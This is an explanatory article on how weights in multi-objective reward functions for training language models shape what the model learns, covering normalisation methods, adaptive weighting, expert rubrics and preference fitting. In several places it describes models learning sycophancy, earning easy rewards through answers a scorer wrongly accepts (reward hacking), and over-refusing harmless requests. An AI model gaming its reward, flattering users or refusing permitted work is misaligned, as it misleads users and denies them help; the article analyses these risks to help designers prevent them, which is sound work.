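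Tighter limits produced safer models in Han's experiments. With a calibrated scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm on held-out prompts of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The last figure exceeds the 5% limit because the procedure enforces the limit only on the training prompts and only as the scorer measures it.

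## Why a stated weight differs from actual influence

A weight in a composite reward sets how much a point on one score counts relative to a point on another. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so how often a score decides which answer wins also depends on how much it differs between those answers. If every answer earns 0.8 for safety, safety adds the same amount to every reward and drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average, whatever its weight.

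### Effective influence

The effective influence of a score is the share of the differences in the composite reward that it accounts for:

eᵢ = wᵢ · Cov(sᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The variance, Var(R), is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean. The covariance, Cov(sᵢ, R), is positive when answers with a high sᵢ tend to have high rewards, and negative when they tend to have low ones. The influences of all the scores add up to one because the weighted scores add up to R.

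When scores are uncorrelated, each one's influence is proportional to the square of its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, with the whole product squared. Clarity with a weight of 0.3 can therefore have more influence than grounding with a weight of 0.7 if clarity scores vary widely and most answers get similar grounding scores.

| | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Effective influence |
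|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 13% |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 87% |

The designer meant grounding to count more than twice as much as clarity, but in training clarity counts nearly seven times as much as grounding. To have 70% of the influence, grounding would need a weight of about 0.90.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the grounding scores vary so little. If the answers are about equally well supported, clarity should determine which ones rank higher, and the weights are working as intended. But if the scorer gives 0.85 to a sound answer and 0.80 to one with an invented figure, its narrow range of scores gives grounding less influence than the designer intended. The standard deviations are the same in both cases, so the designer has to read some of the answers to tell which one applies.

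An objective's influence depends on how much its scores vary between answers to the same prompt. Grounding scores may vary widely across a dataset because some prompts come with better documents, yet hardly vary between answers to any one prompt. A designer who calculates standard deviations over the whole dataset would then overestimate grounding's influence.

A score's influence can differ greatly from its weight within a single group, as the café answers show. With the grounding-heavy weights, grounding has a weight of 0.35 and an effective influence of 84%, while clarity has a weight of 0.20 and an influence of 1%. With the clarity-heavy weights, clarity and actionability both have weights of 0.4, but their influences are 42% and 74%, while grounding's is −8% and safety's is −7%. A negative influence means the reward tends to be higher where that score is lower, even though its weight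 is positive. The agreeable answer B has the highest reward and the worst grounding, so training on this group favors poorly grounded answers.

People who build rankings of countries and universities have the same problem. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six composite indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the weights hardly ever matched the variables' actual importance. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the index. Standardising the variables (subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation) corrects this. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then has an effective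 influence of 39%, and publications only 23%.

Paruolo and colleagues trace the formula for effective influence to Stanley and Wang's 1968 work on educational testing. They prefer a different measure, the expected fraction by which the index's variance would shrink if one variable were held fixed. Unlike effective influence, this measure is never negative, and it also captures curved relationships. They are right that a negative number can't be a share of variance, but the sign of effective influence is informative in training. They also found that, because of correlations, often no set of non-negative weights could achieve the intended importance.

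Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of unequal scales in language-model training in *Two is better than one*. They trained models on maths problems without an answer key, using two rewards. One was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, which runs from 0 to 1. The other was the model's confidence in its own wording, whose scale depends on the size of the vocabulary. When they combined the two before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the training update as agreement did, and accuracy on later tests was worse.

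### One impression counted several times

One judge often supplies several of the scores, and its overall impression of an answer can raise all of them, which psychologists call the halo effect. Suppose a separate checker scores grounding, one judge scores safety, clarity and actionability, and all four scores have equal weights and equal spreads. If the scores are uncorrelated, each has 25% of the influence on the total. If the judge's three scores correlate at 0.7 with each other but not with grounding, grounding's influence falls to 12% and the judge's scores account for the other 88%. Adding a fifth score from the same judge, perhaps for professional tone, would reduce grounding's influence to 7%, even though its weight would be 20%.

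Scores for different qualities can correlate without a halo, since careful writers tend to be both clear and accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, estimated how much halo remained after allowing for the essays' real quality. On one set of essays, the median value for the language-model judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study had shown more halo in the models, but the people and models had marked different traits. The estimates are also fragile, since values for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. Still, the results give no reason to think that model judges are more prone to halo than people.

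Genuine correlation shifts effective influence as much as halo does, but the two need different remedies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests, following earlier work that recommends this to avoid halo. Separate judgements require one request per criterion and leave genuine correlations in place. To deal with those, the designer has to lower the weights of the overlapping scores or merge them into one.

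A judge may also apply hidden weights within a single score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) altered a strong model's answers to break one criterion at a time, then had language-model judges grade them again. The judges heavily penalized a sarcastic tone but were fairly lenient about major factual errors. Newer judges may do better. But if the clarity and actionability scores both depend partly on tone, the composite reward counts tone twice, even though tone isn't in the list of weights.

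### Normalising the total or each score

GRPO adds up each answer's weighted scores, then normalises the totals within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in the NVIDIA paper *GDPO* that dividing by the standard deviation of the totals discards information. In their simplest example, the model writes two answers to a question, and two tests each score every answer 0 or 1.

In the first case, one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, which gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. In the second case, the better answer passes both tests, and the totals are 0 and 2. The gap is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are again ±0.7071. (The example divides by n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by n would give ±1.)

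GDPO instead normalises each score separately within the group before multiplying the results by the weights and adding them. In the first case, only the test that separates the answers contributes, at ±0.7071. In the second, each test contributes ±0.7071.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.7071 | ±0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±1.4142 |

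A final step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, so they do not grow as the designer adds scores. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed to converge. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already proposed a similar correction and tested it on machine translation and instruction following. It adjusts each reward by its variance so that all contribute evenly.

Normalising each score corrects for unequal spreads, so clarity in the earlier example would lose the advantage it got from its wide scale. The influences would still not equal the weights. With uncorrelated scores, influence depends on the square of the weight, so weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give influences of 84% and 16%. Normalising also doesn't remove correlations between scores.

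The drawback of normalising each score separately is that the trade-off between scores is no longer fixed, but depends on which answers the model happened to sample. With the grounding-heavy weights, the ordinary sum puts the agreeable café answer B just above the evasive answer C, at 0.64 against 0.635. After separate normalisation, C is clearly ahead of B, at −0.14 against −0.32, although A still ranks first. This happens mainly because the three safety scores are close together and normalising widens the gaps between them.

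Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the case for GDPO to graded scores. Working at Apple on image captions, they rewarded correctness, coverage, and a combination of clarity, fluency and coherence. They note that GRPO cannot distinguish two answers with the same total, whatever their scores on each objective, and report that normalising the rewards separately worked better. But a weighted sum is meant to treat equal totals equally, and if the weights and scales are right, the two answers are equally good and should have the same advantage. The argument for GDPO is strongest when the designer has no good reason to trust the scales.

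Separate normalisation also removes information about the size of a penalty. Suppose a penalty of size p applies to one of 16 answers. The average is −p/16, the standard deviation is p/4, and the penalised answer gets a normalised value of

(−p + p/16) / (p/4) = −3.75

The p cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 10. The designer can control its strength only through the weight applied afterwards. The penalty is also stronger when it is rare. If it applied to eight of the 16 answers, each would get only −0.97. The extra strength is useful when the penalty is for a fabricated source, but less so when it is for a misplaced comma or results from a scoring error. GRPO has the same effect when all the answers score equally on everything else, as probably happened with Wang and colleagues' small penalty for consulting safety rules.

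In Liu and colleagues' first set of experiments, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and a model with three billion reached 40.9% and 39.2%. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the smaller model never learned the format. This was probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so differences in the format reward stayed comparatively small.

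In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on the same task and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was ahead on the smaller model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but behind on the larger one, 35.6% to 36.3%. Its benefit in tool use therefore seems real but small, and not entirely reliable.

### A length weight with little effect

Even with normalised scores, a weight may have little effect on what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition maths problems with two rewards. One gave a point for the correct final answer, and the other gave a point for staying within 4,000 tokens, which is much easier. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while the correctness reward temporarily fell.

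To prioritise correctness, they kept its weight at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest. It changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25. They attribute this to the model maximising an easy reward first across a wide range of weights. A designer who lowered the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 and saw little change might wrongly conclude that length and correctness did not conflict.

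They then gated a single term by giving the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer now earned nothing. The table shows AIME results, including those of the model before this training.

| | Accuracy | Over-length answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
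| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training with the ordinary length reward lowered the model's accuracy. With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also led to more over-length answers. The contest has only 30 problems, so this gain is little more than one extra problem solved. On four other sets of maths problems, accuracy with GDPO changed by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. The evidence that the weight controls answer length is firmer. Once the length reward depended on correctness, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers, as a designer would expect.

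These experiments used rewards that a program can check, and the length condition works because every problem has a known correct answer. For business or medical advice, the condition would have to be something like a grounding score above a threshold, and the scorer would sometimes be wrong. A model could then earn the easy reward with answers that the scorer wrongly accepts. The general problem probably carries over, since fluency and format are easier to improve than sound judgement, but the right weights and the size of the gain may be quite different.

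### Scores that stop varying

A score's effective influence changes during training. As the model masters one quality, its answers get similar scores for that quality, so the score varies less and has less influence. The remaining variation may be mostly scorer noise.

In the tool-calling task, He and colleagues found that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 training steps, before the format reward had made much progress. They use small invented examples to show the harm this can cause. In one, four answers all score close to 1.0 on a mastered quality, with random differences of about 0.03. On a second quality, one answer has just begun to succeed and scores 0.04, while the others score zero. When GRPO adds the scores, the noise cancels the progress, so the improving answer gets an advantage of zero while another gets +1.63 by luck. GDPO avoids this error but can make a similar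 one, because it scales the noise in a mastered score up to the same size as a real difference.

The SAW method recalculates the weights at every training step, making each score's weight proportional to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A score with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a coefficient of 0.02. One with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20 has a coefficient of 0.67, so it would get about 97% of their combined weight.

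On tool calling, adding SAW to GRPO raised overall accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for the smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for the larger. Added to GDPO, it raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% and from 35.6% to 36.6%. He and colleagues also trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, with separate rewards for quality and conciseness. SAW raised the combined score from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The same judge supplied the training reward and the final scores, so part of the gain may be specific to that judge. SAW added less than 3% to training time, compared with around 160% to 190% for a method that calculates a separate update direction for each reward.

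The gains are small, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two rewards at a time. Treating a score that rarely varies as uninformative is also risky. Suppose one answer in a thousand is unsafe and scores 0, while the rest score 1. Next to a clarity score with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, safety would get about 9% of the weight, although its rare failures may be what the designer cares about most. SAW allows the designer to multiply its weights by fixed priorities, and a system with a safety score would need them.

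*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts weights according to how far each score is from its maximum, instead of how much it varies. The paper studies open-ended writing tasks, where a language model judges answers against a rubric. Easy criteria such as fluency reach high scores early, while harder ones lag. With fixed weights, a polished answer can then score higher than one that meets a decisive requirement of the task.

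The method first estimates how nearly the model has satisfied each criterion. This estimate, P, is the average score as a fraction of the maximum, with the answers that earn the highest rewards counting more. In slightly simplified notation, the new weight is

wᵢ(new) ∝ wᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ)²

If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.9 and 0.5, the factors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the harder criterion gets 96% of the weight. The software rescales the weights to keep their total the same, then recalculates the reward from the existing scores.

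Huang and colleagues trained three models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and tested them on six benchmarks. The method raised the average score by 1.38 to 2.50 points over the best fixed weights for each model. On HealthBench, the medical test, each model gained about 1.5 points. They also tried a hard gate and a rule based on the minimum score, but both averaged lower than plain weighted sums on all three models. Because this work covers general requests and health questions, it is better evidence about advice than the maths and tool-calling experiments are. But several of its benchmarks are scored by language models, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the judge used in training.

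The two methods can give the same criterion very different weights. If every answer scores 0.4 on a criterion, SAW gives it almost no weight because the scores don't differ, while Focal Reward gives it a large weight because there is room to improve. That large weight has no effect while the scores are identical, but if they are low because the scorer is harsh or erratic, the method will amplify the scorer's errors. Both methods also change how the criteria trade off against each other during training, so a weight the designer chose to express a real priority, such as safety over brevity, becomes only a starting point.

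### When one objective rises and another falls

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain how training on a combined reward can make one of its own components worse. For a small training step of size η, they show that

change in average sᵢ ≈ η · Cov(sᵢ, R)

The covariance is computed across answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts, and it also appears in the formula for effective influence. For a score with a positive weight, the sign of its effective influence therefore predicts whether the next step will raise or lower that score. The size of the influence is the score's share of the immediate gain in reward. With the clarity-heavy café weights, grounding has an influence of −8%, so a small step on those three answers lowers average grounding even though the total reward rises.

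For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(sᵢ, R) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Grounding's variance always adds to its influence on the combined reward. But if well-grounded answers tend to be less clear and less actionable, grounding's covariances with clarity and actionability are negative and can outweigh its variance. These covariances depend on the answers the model currently writes, so two qualities can conflict at one stage of training and not at another.

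Lu and Jiang tested how often one objective gets worse as another improves. In their main experiments, they trained models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and compared ten ways of combining the rewards, including plain weighted sums, Lagrange multipliers and a Tchebycheff method. They counted interference when one objective fell from its peak by more than noise, and by more than 15% of its range, while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19.

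Training can also become unstable with only one reward, so a separate model was trained on each objective for comparison. The model trained only on accuracy finished with 53.5% of the test problems correct, 5.9 points below its peak. The model trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards finished with 35.9% correct, 14.1 points below its peak. Most of the 14.1-point decline therefore came from combining the objectives.

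The same thing happened outside maths. On a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In news summarisation, average length fell from 44 tokens to about four. Faithfulness to the article rose, because a four-token summary has little room for error, but the score for covering the article's content dropped from 0.24 to 0.05. For a reward built around grounding, the summarisation result is the most worrying, as an extreme version of the evasive café answer.

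Interference also depended heavily on the model. Of the 19 maths runs that showed it, 18 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On a newer Qwen3 model of similar size, most methods improved all three objectives together. Weights that work well on one model may therefore fail on its predecessor or successor, even with the same scorers and prompts.

The covariance formula explains only some of the declines. In a test of following explicit instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the reward on 42% of prompts, and it fell slightly while instruction-following improved. But on the maths problems, accuracy fell well below its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Coverage in the summaries collapsed with negative covariances on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the formula describes a single small step, not the result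 of a long run. A negative covariance is therefore a useful warning, but an objective can still decline when its covariance is positive.

They also turned the formula into a training method, COVER, which raises an objective's weight whenever a closely related covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried for accuracy, final accuracy on the maths problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the conciseness score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The measured covariance never reached that target, so the method kept raising the accuracy weight until it made up 74% of the total. In this case it in effect followed a schedule that steadily favoured accuracy, and a designer might get some of the same benefit by setting a higher weight at the start. COVER did not prevent the collapse in the summaries. On a seven-billion-parameter model, only one of the targets they tried reliably reduced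 the fall in accuracy and finished above the plain weighted sum.

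## How weights are chosen

Most published weights began as someone's judgement about how many points each quality should get. Developers can also infer weights from people's choices between answers, try several weightings and keep the one that performs best in tests, or calculate weights from the scores themselves.

### Points assigned by experts

Doctors set the points in the medical test HealthBench. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries up to 10 points, or as few as −10 if it describes a fault. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is

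score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose one conversation has criteria worth 10, 5 and 3 points, and a fault worth −8. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but has the fault scores (10 + 3 − 8) / 18 = 0.28. How much a point counts depends on the total available in the conversation, so five points are worth 28% of the score here but 10% in a conversation with 50 points available.

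*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, points out that HealthBench, like other plain weighted sums, sets no minimum that an answer must reach to earn credit. ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason why one criterion earns more points than another. This is a fair objection to expert-assigned points in general, because the points alone don't show why a doctor gave a criterion 7 instead of 4, or whether a second doctor would have agreed.

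In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI used simpler weights to train a model. They had language models write criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They then chose one weight for each label. In the table for the medical questions, the last column can be calculated from the other two.

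| Label | Weight | Share of criteria | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 30.7% | 42% |
| Important | 0.7 | 34.1% | 33% |
| Optional | 0.3 | 22.1% | 9% |
| Pitfall (points for avoiding it) | 0.9 | 13.1% | 16% |

The reward is the fraction of the total weight that an answer earns. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The question's seven criteria are worth 5.3 points in total. An answer that recommends all 780 units without a warning fails the criteria on the safe dose (1.0), the reason for partial correction (0.7) and the risk of overcorrection (0.9). It can still earn the other 2.7 points, or 51% of the total, by applying the formula, showing the steps,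 using the patient's data and interpreting his test result.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving the judge all the criteria and labels and having it rate the whole answer from 1 to 10, instead of using a fixed weighted sum. They say that fixed weighted sums offer more control but "can be brittle" and difficult to tune. The judge still weights the criteria, but implicitly, so a designer can't read or adjust the weights.

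Later papers kept the weighted criteria but changed how faults count. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of the points' absolute values. For any one prompt, this only shifts and rescales HealthBench's score, so GRPO would calculate the same advantages from either formula. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, makes a bigger change by cancelling the credit for the final answer and every positive criterion when a pitfall is confirmed. Under that rule, the dangerous bicarbonate answer would lose its 51%.

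### Asking what a full swing is worth

An expert can't sensibly say whether grounding matters more than clarity without knowing how much of each is at stake. Decision analysts therefore use swing weighting, which builds on Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). They ask how valuable it would be to move each score from its worst level to its best.

For the café answers, the designer starts by imagining an answer with the group's lowest score on every quality. She then chooses the one score she would most want to raise to the group's highest level. Suppose she chooses grounding and gives that improvement 100 points. She judges the other improvements relative to it, and gives actionability 50, clarity 30 and safety 20. To turn these points into weights, she divides each by the difference between the group's highest and lowest scores on that quality, then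 rescales the results to add up to one.

| | Worst to best | Points for the swing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.3 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.44 |
| Actionability | 0.2 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.19 |
| Clarity | 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Safety | 0.7 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.18 |

Actionability has more points than clarity but a slightly lower weight, because its points are spread over a swing of 0.7 instead of 0.4. With these weights, the correct answer A earns 0.80, the evasive answer C 0.62 and the agreeable answer B 0.60. If the designer had used each quality's share of the points directly as its weight, B would have narrowly beaten C.

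Safety has the lowest weight only because all three answers are fairly safe. If one of them had explained how to falsify the shop's accounts and scored 0.1, the experts might have given the most points to moving safety from 0.1 to 1.0. Weights based on three mild answers could be badly wrong for a model that later produces a dangerous one. The designer can reduce this risk by setting each range according to the worst answer that training might plausibly produce, and showing the experts an example of it.

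The designer should also check whether an improvement in one quality is worth the same at every level of the others. Making answer B clearer may do harm by making a false promise more convincing. If clarity is valuable only in a well-grounded answer, a weighted sum cannot represent that with any weights, and a gate or a product is a better choice.

### Fitting weights to people's choices

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to put numbers on their reasons. A designer can collect such choices and find the weights that best explain them. For answers y and y′, the usual model is

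P( y preferred to y′ ) = σ( Σ wᵢ Δsᵢ )

where Δsᵢ is the first answer's score on quality i minus the second's. The formula resembles the one for training a reward model, but the only numbers to learn are the weights.

A fitted weight reflects both how much people care about an objective and how accurately the scorer measures it. Suppose raters care a great deal about grounding, but the grounding scorer is often wrong. Its scores will then predict their choices poorly, so the fit will give grounding a low weight. That weight makes sense for predicting choices, but a designer could mistake it for evidence that people care little about grounding.

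A more serious problem is circularity. If raters like agreement, the fit will give sycophancy a positive weight. Suppose earlier choices suggest weights of 2 for grounding and 1 each for safety, clarity and actionability. Comparing the agreeable answer B with the correct answer A gives

2 × (−0.6) + 1 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.9

These weights predict that 29% of café owners would prefer B. If 70% actually prefer it, the sum has to be +0.85. B's sycophancy score is 0.9 higher than A's, so a sycophancy weight of about +1.9 would raise the sum to that value. The designer meant to penalise sycophancy, but the fitted reward increases with it. User approval still affects the reward through the weights, even though the reward includes no approval score.

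Leaving sycophancy out of the fit doesn't solve this, because the fit then tends to raise the weights on qualities that correlate with agreement, such as clarity and actionability in this example, and to lower the weight on grounding. A better approach is to include sycophancy in the fit and then replace its weight with a negative one. The other weights then describe how people choose between equally sycophantic answers. This works only if the sycophancy scorer is good, because any agreement it misses will still affect the other weights.

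The size of the effect depends on whose choices the designer uses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one in three public datasets, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

One set of weights may also not suit every request, since someone asking for a shopping list and someone asking about a lump want different things. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, therefore uses a small neural network to set the weights for each prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that such networks need extra training data and make the weights harder to inspect. Weights that vary by prompt can also make the circularity harder to notice. If people want agreement mainly when they are upset, the network could learn to reward it mainly then, and the average weights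 would look harmless.

### Fitting weights to a written policy

OpenAI avoided this circularity by fitting weights to rankings that came from written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests briefly and politely, and helps with harmless ones. In one of their experiments, some human annotators had favoured responding to people considering self-harm with the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use in other countries. Correcting such preferences often means collecting new ratings.

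Mu and colleagues first broke the policy into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a given answer. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the instructions given to this model. They also had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request the chatbot should refuse, the four might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer that complied. The policy determined how they should rank.

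They added a weighted sum of the estimated probabilities to the score from an existing reward model for helpfulness, and chose weights that made the total follow the policy's ranking. For each pair of answers, the fit minimises

loss = max( 0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer) )

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 2.0 and a good refusal 0.5. The weighted sum then has to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 to bring the loss to zero. The right weights therefore depend on the helpfulness model, and a team that replaces that model needs to fit them again. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of response were enough.

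The researchers then trained three large models and judged their answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training data or reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with the rule-based reward was slightly less safe than the one trained with human ratings, but it avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The judges were team members who knew the policy well, so the results measure how closely each model followed OpenAI's policy, not whether users would agree with it. The two models were trained with entirely different sources of safety feedback, so the comparison can't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

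This approach needs a policy precise enough to rank answers. Writing one is realistic for the style of a refusal but harder for business advice, where two good answers may differ in ways the rules don't cover. A few rules may still cover the most important cases. A rule against confirming a forecast that the user's own figures contradict would rank answer A above answer B, regardless of which one café owners prefer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers such as Gunjal and colleagues moved towards separate criteria for each prompt, which cover more situations but again leave open who sets the points.

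### Trying several weightings

A team can also try several weightings and compare the results. Reranking does this without training a new model for each weighting. The model writes a set of answers to each prompt, the scorers rate them once, and the software recalculates the totals under each weighting and picks the answer with the highest total. With five scores and weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, there are 1,001 possible weightings. A computer can rerank existing answers under all of them in moments, but training 1,001 models would be far too expensive. Reranking can only choose among answers the model already writes, so it can't reveal new habits the model would develop if trained on those weights.

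The results also depend on who picks the weights and what measure they use. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models safer, adds separate rewards for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness to a basic safety reward. The researchers trained models with several ratios of these three weights. Heavily skewed ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable, and they chose 1:1:1 because it gave the best results on two benchmarks of safety compliance. But safety benchmarks are a poor way to decide how much usefulness should count. A team that also tested for unnecessary refusals might have chosen differently.

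Different measures can favour different weights. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* varied the weight on safety examples in a model's training data, which involves a similar choice. As the weight rose, a Llama model's answers to risky patient questions became more cautious, but its HealthBench score peaked at an intermediate weight, as did a Qwen model's. Searching over weights shows the options, but someone still has to decide how much medical quality to give up for caution.

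Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer project rated answers on five scales, which *HelpSteer* (2023) defines as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity don't measure quality, so even whether their weights should be positive or negative is a choice. The scales also overlap. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an answer gets full marks for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail, which also makes it more helpful. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter reward model to predict all five ratings and, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), combined them with a weighted sum. The model scored 92.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank the better of two answers higher.

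Li, Chen and colleagues say that HelpSteer's developers searched for weights using benchmark data. If so, the benchmark result partly measures how well they fitted the weights to the benchmark. The team should choose weights on one set of prompts and report results on another. With five weights, the distortion is probably small, but it grows with the number of weights and the number of combinations tried.

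### Weights from the spread of the scores

Li, Chen and colleagues propose a rule for setting the weights that needs no search and no human choices. They took ten safety criteria, such as avoiding discrimination, and had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on each. They then calculated the entropy of each criterion's ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Criteria with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another.

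Their method, ENCORE, therefore gives these criteria less weight:

wₖ ∝ exp( −Hₖ / τ )

Hₖ is the entropy of criterion k, and τ, set to 2, controls the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment is fairly mild. On a five-point scale, entropy ranges from 0 to about 1.61 (the natural logarithm of five), so no criterion can have more than 2.24 times the weight of another.

With an eight-billion-parameter reward model, ENCORE ranked 88.5% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a network that set weights for each prompt, like ArmoRM's. Most of ENCORE's advantage over equal weights came from one of the five groups of prompts, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, ENCORE reached 83.1%, random weights averaged 80.6%, and equal weights reached 77.7%. Random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points in that test,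 which suggests that differences of a few points are weak evidence for any particular method. Li, Chen and colleagues also did not train a language model on ENCORE's reward.

They prove that if a criterion doesn't rate the preferred answers higher, fitting weights to people's choices will leave its weight near zero. But their theoretical argument has a gap, because they use "maximally entropic" to mean uninformative. If a criterion gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one, its entropy is as high as possible on a two-point scale, even though it is right every time.

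The correlation they found may instead be typical of safety criteria. Most answers don't contain slurs or reveal private data, so a good scorer gives nearly all of them the same high rating and marks down a few clear violations. ENCORE then gives the criterion a large weight, while SAW, which weights scores by their relative variation, would give it a small one. For clarity or actionability, where good answers differ by degrees, a wide spread of ratings may show that the scorer is working well.

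Entropy also differs from disagreement among raters, because one judge's ratings can vary widely across answers even if every other judge would give the same ratings. A designer might still reduce the weight of criteria that people disagree about, on the grounds that they are unreliable. *Poolwise* (2026) reports how well one annotator's HelpSteer2 ratings matched the others', with a reliability of 0.63 for correctness and only 0.26 for coherence. The coherence figure could be low because nearly all the answers were coherent, leaving annotators only small differences to rate, so it doesn't show that readers don't care about coherence.

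The medical evidence gives a stronger reason for caution about reducing a criterion's weight when raters disagree on it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by doctors about whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and more often on criteria about emergency referrals (25.8%) than on those about hedging (19.2%). Reducing weights in line with disagreement would therefore make the emergency referral criteria count for less relative to the hedging criteria.

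Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreement remains unexplained. Still, when raters disagree about an important criterion, clearer instructions, more context or more raters are better remedies than a lower weight.

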